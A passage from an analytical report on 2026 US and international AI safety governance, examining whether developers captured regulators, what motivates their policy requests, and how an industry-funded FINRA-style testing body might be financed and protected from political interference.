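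State laws are better evidence, because several have passed. CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and an earlier proposal by Anthropic. All nine ask developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce each model's risks. The strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. For example, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely met strong industry resistance, and the governor vetoed it. The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all omit this requirement.

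A law that mirrors industry practice can still change what companies do, because practice varies among them. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven developers reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism. A legal duty to assess such risks would presumably require new work from some of the other four.

### Did the industry cause it?

The removal of outside evaluation requirements from two state bills is the nearest thing to a documented case of capture. New York's bill at first required developers to have their models evaluated by a third party, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was dropped before the governor signed the bill. California's legislature added a similar requirement in July 2025 and removed it before final passage, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. CSIS says both requirements were dropped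 amid industry opposition.

Here policy moved toward what the industry wanted, and the industry acted to bring that about. It is less clear whether the public lost much. Khan doubts that a pool of qualified auditors exists yet, so the audit duty might have produced mostly paperwork for the first few years. CSIS also does not show what legislators would have done without the opposition. Illinois kept the duty in its law, and OpenAI says it supported that law. Weak, corrosive capture plausibly describes what happened in New York and California, but the evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard.

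CSIS prefers a different explanation, which it calls coevolution. The same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on many of these frameworks at once and carried ideas from one to another. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported the vetoed California bill and then chaired a working group for the European code. Shared experts would produce similar rules even if no company wanted to weaken them. The two explanations are hard to separate, however, because CSIS finds the same handful of companies taking part in every process.

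Attempts at influence are common. Researchers who presented their work at a conference in June 2026 coded 100 news articles about AI policy, including 75 Reuters reports from around the AI summits of 2023, 2024 and 2025. They defined 27 ways in which companies can influence government, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks. They recorded 249 instances and found at least one in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles. But the coding involved a lot of judgment. The two people who read each article initially chose the same labels for only 21 of the 100 and had no label in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Many of the instances were of companies ignoring or misreading existing laws, such as those on copyright, which may be illegal but is not what Carpenter and Moss mean by capture. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not examine whether any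 of this changed a policy.

Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried most about subtler methods. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Developers can set the agenda by choosing how to measure safety, and OpenAI's plan gives them an opening to do so. The institute would develop its measures of AI-driven research with developers and rely partly on data they supply. Khan regards this as a more lasting source of influence than the law, because whoever defines the measure decides what counts as dangerous. Much of the expertise is inside the companies, so the institute could hardly exclude them. But it could publish its methods, have outsiders check them and decide the final wording itself, as Khan recommends.

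Most of the missing evidence concerns private conversations, such as what developers told White House officials about the testing framework in August. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from within, have the powers to trace this kind of influence, but worries they are too busy.

### The White House's part

Defenders of the developers have a good reply to the charge that the industry captured the US institute. The White House removed the institute's director, Collin Burns, and an official there told the institute to pause its public reports, but no public evidence shows that a developer asked for either. Burns's removal is even evidence against capture. He was removed for having worked at a leading AI company, which probably wouldn't have happened if the industry controlled the institute.

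The government also acted against developers' commercial interests when it restricted Mythos and Fable in mid-June and later delayed GPT-5.6. A rival might have welcomed either decision, but the industry as a whole had little to gain.

The halt to public reports spared American developers some bad publicity. But under Carpenter and Moss's test, such a benefit doesn't show capture unless the companies worked to obtain it, and security officials had their own reasons for secrecy. The institute's troubles look more like political control than capture, and the two need different remedies. Rules on conflicts of interest and on hiring from industry can limit capture, but they would not have protected the institute from the White House. A fixed term for the director or a legal duty to publish might have protected it.

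OpenAI's plan contained something close to that duty. The developer would have had to publish the findings, so they could have reached the public even if an official silenced the institute. Yet OpenAI, like the other developers, does not seem to have protested publicly when the government did nearly the opposite.

The reply applies only to the present institute, so it cannot settle whether developers would capture a permanent one with mandatory powers. They would have much more to gain from lenient tests under such an institute.

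### Why a developer might ask for oversight

| Possible motive | What it predicts | What developers did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping competitors out | Rules that burden small companies | OpenAI asked Congress to exempt startups and small developers |
| Getting a lenient supervisor | Tests that cannot stop a release, and little money for testers | OpenAI opposed approvals but asked for more testing money; Anthropic wanted a power to block |
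| Concern about the danger | Support for duties that cost the company something, and defense of the testers | Both companies accepted mandatory tests; neither publicly defended the institute in its troubles |
| Escaping state laws | Insistence on a federal override | OpenAI wanted an override but endorsed several state bills |
| Limiting liability | Legal protection for companies that comply | OpenAI's plan rejects blanket protection but sets no standard |

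Of the possible motives, keeping competitors out has the least support, though it is the one critics of Anthropic usually have in mind. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), however, argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes fast, regulators know less than companies, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Those conditions make it easier for companies to influence policy for any purpose, including getting weak rules.

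Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* makes the same criticism of the September proposals. OpenAI's opposition to approvals fits this explanation well, but its request for testing money does not. Under its plan, a slow institute would not hold up a developer after the deadline, so a company that only wanted easy tests should prefer the institute to stay underfunded. Altman may have offered the money as an alternative to a veto, and members of Congress who want to do something about AI accept an alternative more easily than a refusal.

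OpenAI's desire for a single national law explains a good deal of its behavior. Its June plan is fairly precise about overriding state laws and vague about much of what would replace them. The September endorsements seem to contradict this motive, but the four California bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting them and could affect only the governor's decision. The Next Web adds that OpenAI had said nothing about a Florida proposal for criminal penalties, including the power to suspend an AI company's operations in the state. Still, a company that simply wanted to escape state regulation had no need to endorse four more state bills.

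Liability is harder to assess because OpenAI says little about it in its plan. It opposes "blanket safe harbors," meaning general immunity for companies that follow the rules, but does not say whether a company sued after a disaster could cite its compliance as evidence that it had taken proper care. Even that limited defense could be worth more than the cost of the tests to a developer facing a very large claim.

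By July, developers also had reason to want a settled procedure of any kind, because the government had restricted two companies' models without one. Lehane wrote then that the laboratories needed "a consistent and repeatable approach." The restrictions cannot explain the plans of early June, which came before them.

### How much a request reveals

A policy request is the strongest evidence of a developer's motives when a developer with other motives would be unlikely to make it. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to want effective tests or lenient ones. If 90 percent of developers that want effective tests would ask for more money for testing, and 60 percent of those that want lenient tests would too, the request raises the probability that the developer wants effective tests only from 50 to 60 percent. A request for a power to block releases should count for more.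 If 40 percent of developers that want effective tests would make it, but only 5 percent of the others would, it raises the probability from 50 to 89 percent.

That second figure assumes that the request could succeed. If Congress is very unlikely to create such a power, a company can ask for it and gain a reputation for responsibility without ever being subject to it. If 20 percent of the developers that want lenient tests would ask for that reason, the probability falls to 67 percent. Amodei's proposal went well beyond what Washington was considering, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's large payments to groups that campaign for stronger safeguards are stronger evidence, because the company could have spent the money on something else.

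Wei and colleagues, citing press reports, say that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Public statements may therefore reflect what a company wants voters and legislators to think more than what its lobbyists ask for. They are also weak evidence that the company would defend the institute if it came under threat.

In 2027, most Democrats might prefer a bill with strong mandatory tests and no override of state laws. Developers' responses to such a bill would show more about their motives than anything that happened in 2026, because a developer mainly worried about dangerous models would have reason to support it, while one that mainly wanted to be rid of state laws would not.

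## Proposals for an AI overseer paid for by industry

Developers also had different ideas in 2026 about who should run and pay for outside tests. The US institute depends on Congress for about $10 million a year, and the president's officials can replace its director. Google DeepMind proposed a standards body paid for mostly by the industry and modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. In theory, such a body could avoid annual budget fights and interference from the White House. But most of its money might come from about five companies, whose models it would test.

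### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit with more than 3,000 member firms. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join, so it cannot avoid FINRA's rules without leaving the business. Members pay fees based on their income, number of brokers and trading volume.

Suppose FINRA's staff think brokers should warn customers about a risky new kind of fund. They draft a rule, and FINRA's board approves it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, then decides whether the rule takes effect. If it does, FINRA's examiners check that brokers give the warning. A firm that FINRA fines can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

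*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the SEC can also rewrite or delete FINRA's rules, though it rarely edits them. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and the public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. Congress has used similar bodies to oversee futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

### Three versions for AI

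In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed in July 2026 that a new body decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks. Developers would at first submit these models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis wanted most board members to be independent and hoped the body would be working by the end of the year.

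The idea was popular in the industry. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*), and the former White House adviser David Sacks, who usually opposes anything resembling a license, preferred it to direct regulation. Yoshua Bengio accepted that a voluntary start was pragmatic, but Hassabis had given no date for making the tests compulsory, and Bengio asked for a precise plan for doing so.

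Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the version in Claims Journal, the plan was meant to satisfy both AI developers, who disliked the government's improvised restrictions on their models, and Wall Street firms, which feared cyberattacks. Both industries would help set the standards. Banks could be useful allies for an overseer because they lose money when someone uses a model to break into their systems. But it was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what the SEC would do.

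Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April and published the most detailed of the three designs at the end of July. Any developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join the private body. It would be funded by a levy on companies that provide computing power, which they would pass on to their customers. Independent board members would outnumber those from industry by two or three. The US institute's testing staff would leave NIST and become the core of a supervising agency in the Commerce Department. If the private body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency could write one itself.

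### Self-regulation without a supervisor

The federal versions then lost momentum. The administration circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization, but it went no further, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with other leading developers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a change of course, because the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

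*谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to start an AI safety standards body by early 2027 and run it without government supervision. The body would turn the companies' voluntary promises into standards and set qualifications for auditors. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about leading it. They had not decided whether it would test models itself, as the US institute does now. If it did, developers would have less reason to defend the institute or to keep giving it their models.

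This body would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. A developer could refuse to join, or leave after a bad result, and no federal agency could overrule a lenient decision. Competitors that agreed to delay their products might also face an antitrust lawsuit, so the body would have trouble coordinating the slowdown Hassabis described. Not every large developer favored the idea. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

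Trump chose a looser arrangement, the voluntary accord of September 29. He said the same day that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who might sit on it (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)).

### Fees in New York, Europe and the House draft

New York will charge large AI developers for their own oversight. Its amended law on frontier AI takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Frontier developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue must each pay a share of the office's operating costs if they offer frontier models in the state, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents but will not pay.

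The department has long collected such charges. Harris (2025), who ran the department, told legislators in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget* that it gets all its money from the more than 3,000 financial institutions it regulates. But Harris also said it had been underfunded and understaffed a few years earlier, so charging an industry does not guarantee that its regulator gets enough money. The state also spends some of the money from these charges on other programs, including firefighter training and health screening for newborns.

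The European Union charges very large online platforms and search engines for supervision under its Digital Services Act. The yearly fee depends on how many users a service has, and the law caps it at 0.05 percent of the provider's worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged how the European Commission calculated their fees. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months so the Commission could correct this. The companies must still pay, but the rulings show that a few rich payers can afford to challenge the details of a fee in court.

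Because of the cap, a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, and Meta complained that other companies then have to pay more. The same rule would work badly for AI, since a company can train a dangerous model while losing money.

The draft Great American AI Act included license fees for the auditors that developers would have to hire, but the fees would probably raise little. If ten auditors paid $200,000 each, the US institute would collect $2 million a year, or 2 percent of the $100 million the draft would have authorized for it. The auditors could pass the cost on to developers. The institute would also lose income whenever it revoked a bad auditor's license, though at this scale the loss would hardly matter.

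### Splitting a $100 million bill

Suppose a testing body also costs $100 million a year. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so 50 engineers would use half the budget, leaving the rest for computing, security and everything else.

If five developers share the bill equally, each pays $20 million. If they pay in proportion to revenue and the largest earns 40 percent of the group's total, it pays $40 million, nearly as much as all the engineers cost.

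Now suppose the money comes from a levy on $400 billion of yearly spending on computing. A rate of 0.025 percent, or 25 cents on every $1,000, raises the same $100 million. A developer that buys $20 billion of computing bears $5 million of that. However, the cloud company that sells the computing collects the levy and pays it to the body. If the largest cloud company has 30 percent of the market, $30 million of the body's income passes through it.

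| Funding rule | Amount that depends on one company | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, equal shares | $20 million from each | 20 percent |
| Five developers, shares by revenue | $40 million from the largest | 40 percent |
| Computing levy, cost to a large developer | $5 million | 5 percent |
| Computing levy, amount collected by the largest cloud company | $30 million | 30 percent |

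The levy therefore spreads the cost widely, but a few companies may still pay most of it. Some of them, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models. The law would have to cover computing that a company supplies to itself, or Google could avoid much of the levy by using its own data centers.

The levy would also make it easier for the body to grow. If the five payers split the budget equally, another $50 million would cost each of them $10 million, enough to justify a lobbying campaign. Under the levy, the developer in the example would owe only $2.5 million more. In Wilson's terms, the levy would turn a concentrated cost into a diffuse one. Nuclear licensing fees give reactor owners a reason to want a smaller regulator, a problem the levy would partly avoid.

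Paying for an overseer gives a company more influence if it can stop paying. Drug companies cannot withhold their fees from the FDA, but in the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, a developer might be able to withdraw both its money and its models. If one of five equal payers left, the body would lose a fifth of its budget and all its early access to that company's models, which might be the most dangerous ones. A levy on computing would protect the budget but not the access to models.

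*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) recommends agreements that combine several years of funding with guaranteed access, including to models that a developer uses only internally. These agreements would make it harder for a company to withdraw quietly. A company could still break its agreement, so compulsory membership is the stronger safeguard.

### Escaping Congress and the president

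An industry levy could free a private testing body from annual appropriations if Congress made the levy permanent and let the body spend it without the yearly vote that FDA's fees require. Thomas would also set a minimum and maximum levy, as a percentage of computing spending, so that neither the industry nor the supervising agency could underfund the body. But the agency itself would presumably still need money from Congress. The body's rules could not take effect without the agency's approval, so cutting the agency's staff might be enough to stop new rules.

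A government agency can also have its own income. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges the national banks it supervises to fund itself, and can pay its staff more than most federal agencies can. The president can still remove its head. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a government regulator most of the advantages of a FINRA, but thinks it would never let civil servants earn $1 million. Thomas is probably right about salaries, but the concession that Congress could provide most of the advantages makes the case for a private body narrower than it first appears.

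The stronger argument for a private board is that the president could not fire its members. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets presidents remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas expects every federal supervisor to follow the president's wishes. Thomas would let only the board remove its own members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. The White House dismissed Collin Burns after four days, which it could not have done if he had headed such a body.

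But private organizations cannot make binding federal rules on their own. Courts require a government agency to approve the rules, and some have suggested that the agency must also be able to change them. In Thomas's design, the supervisor would also approve the budget, hear appeals and be able to veto new board members. A president who could not fire the board could have the supervisor reject its rules or leave seats empty. Thomas would require the supervisor to explain its actions on rules and would let courts review disputes, but a lawsuit could easily outlast a 30-day review of a model.

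The AI board might not count as private. In 2002 Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies, funded by fees on those companies. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated this audit board as part of the government and struck down some of its members' protection against removal. The AI board would have a better case for being private, because the SEC appoints the audit board's members, whereas the supervisor in Thomas's proposal could only veto candidates. That case would be weakest at the start, when somebody in government would have to choose the first independent members or decide who chooses them.

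A private body would therefore be better protected than the US institute against losing its leaders, and probably against losing its budget. It would be much less protected against a government that refused to approve its rules. Thomas suggests that until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. This temporary version would be weaker still, because a later president might withdraw that support.

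### Objections to a FINRA for AI

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favoring brokerages over investors, and that a former head of enforcement thought its fines were too low. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted," it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that deserved the label. SLCG has a commercial interest in finding bad brokers because it advises law firms on securities lawsuits, but the gap between its count and FINRA's is still large.

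A majority of public members on the board is evidently not enough to ensure strict enforcement, since FINRA's board has one. Thomas's better safeguard lets the supervisor punish developers directly, and penalizes the private body if it fails to enforce its rules. Thomas also expects developers to want their rivals inspected. But with five members, each would know that the others would soon vote on its own case, so they might go easy on each other.

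Thomas's rule for choosing independent members has a similar weakness. A candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the sitting independent members. The rule is meant to select people whom companies respect, but on a board the size of FINRA's, five of the ten industry members could block anyone they considered too strict.

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. Bond issuers could look for a more generous agency, but AI developers couldn't do this if they all had to use the same testing body. The comparison applies better to auditors whom developers hire themselves, even if the government licenses them. Nguyen and colleagues would let the industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining a safe model.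 Taxpayers or donors would have to fund that work, so the most sensitive part of the job might again depend on Congress.

Industry control could also hurt small companies. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) warns against a system that benefits a few established companies, and says self-regulation should be only one part of AI oversight. Hassabis would exempt startups whose models are not at the frontier, but the standards body would set the benchmarks that decide which models are. Thomas would leave the threshold to the supervisor, because established companies would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. New frontier developers would get a vote, and under the levy their costs would depend on how much computing power they bought.

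Unlike a FINRA inspection, a test of an AI model might produce information that would help a foreign government attack a power grid. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would be a major target for spies. They propose publishing general ratings, giving confidential findings to the developer and classifying details of dangerous abilities. A small group of intelligence officials could help the testers understand threats without writing the tests. Thomas points out that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances for this work, which is a good reason to build the supervisor from the US institute's staff. But secrecy also brings back presidential influence, because officials who decide what is classified can keep an embarrassing result from the public even if they cannot fire anyone on the board.
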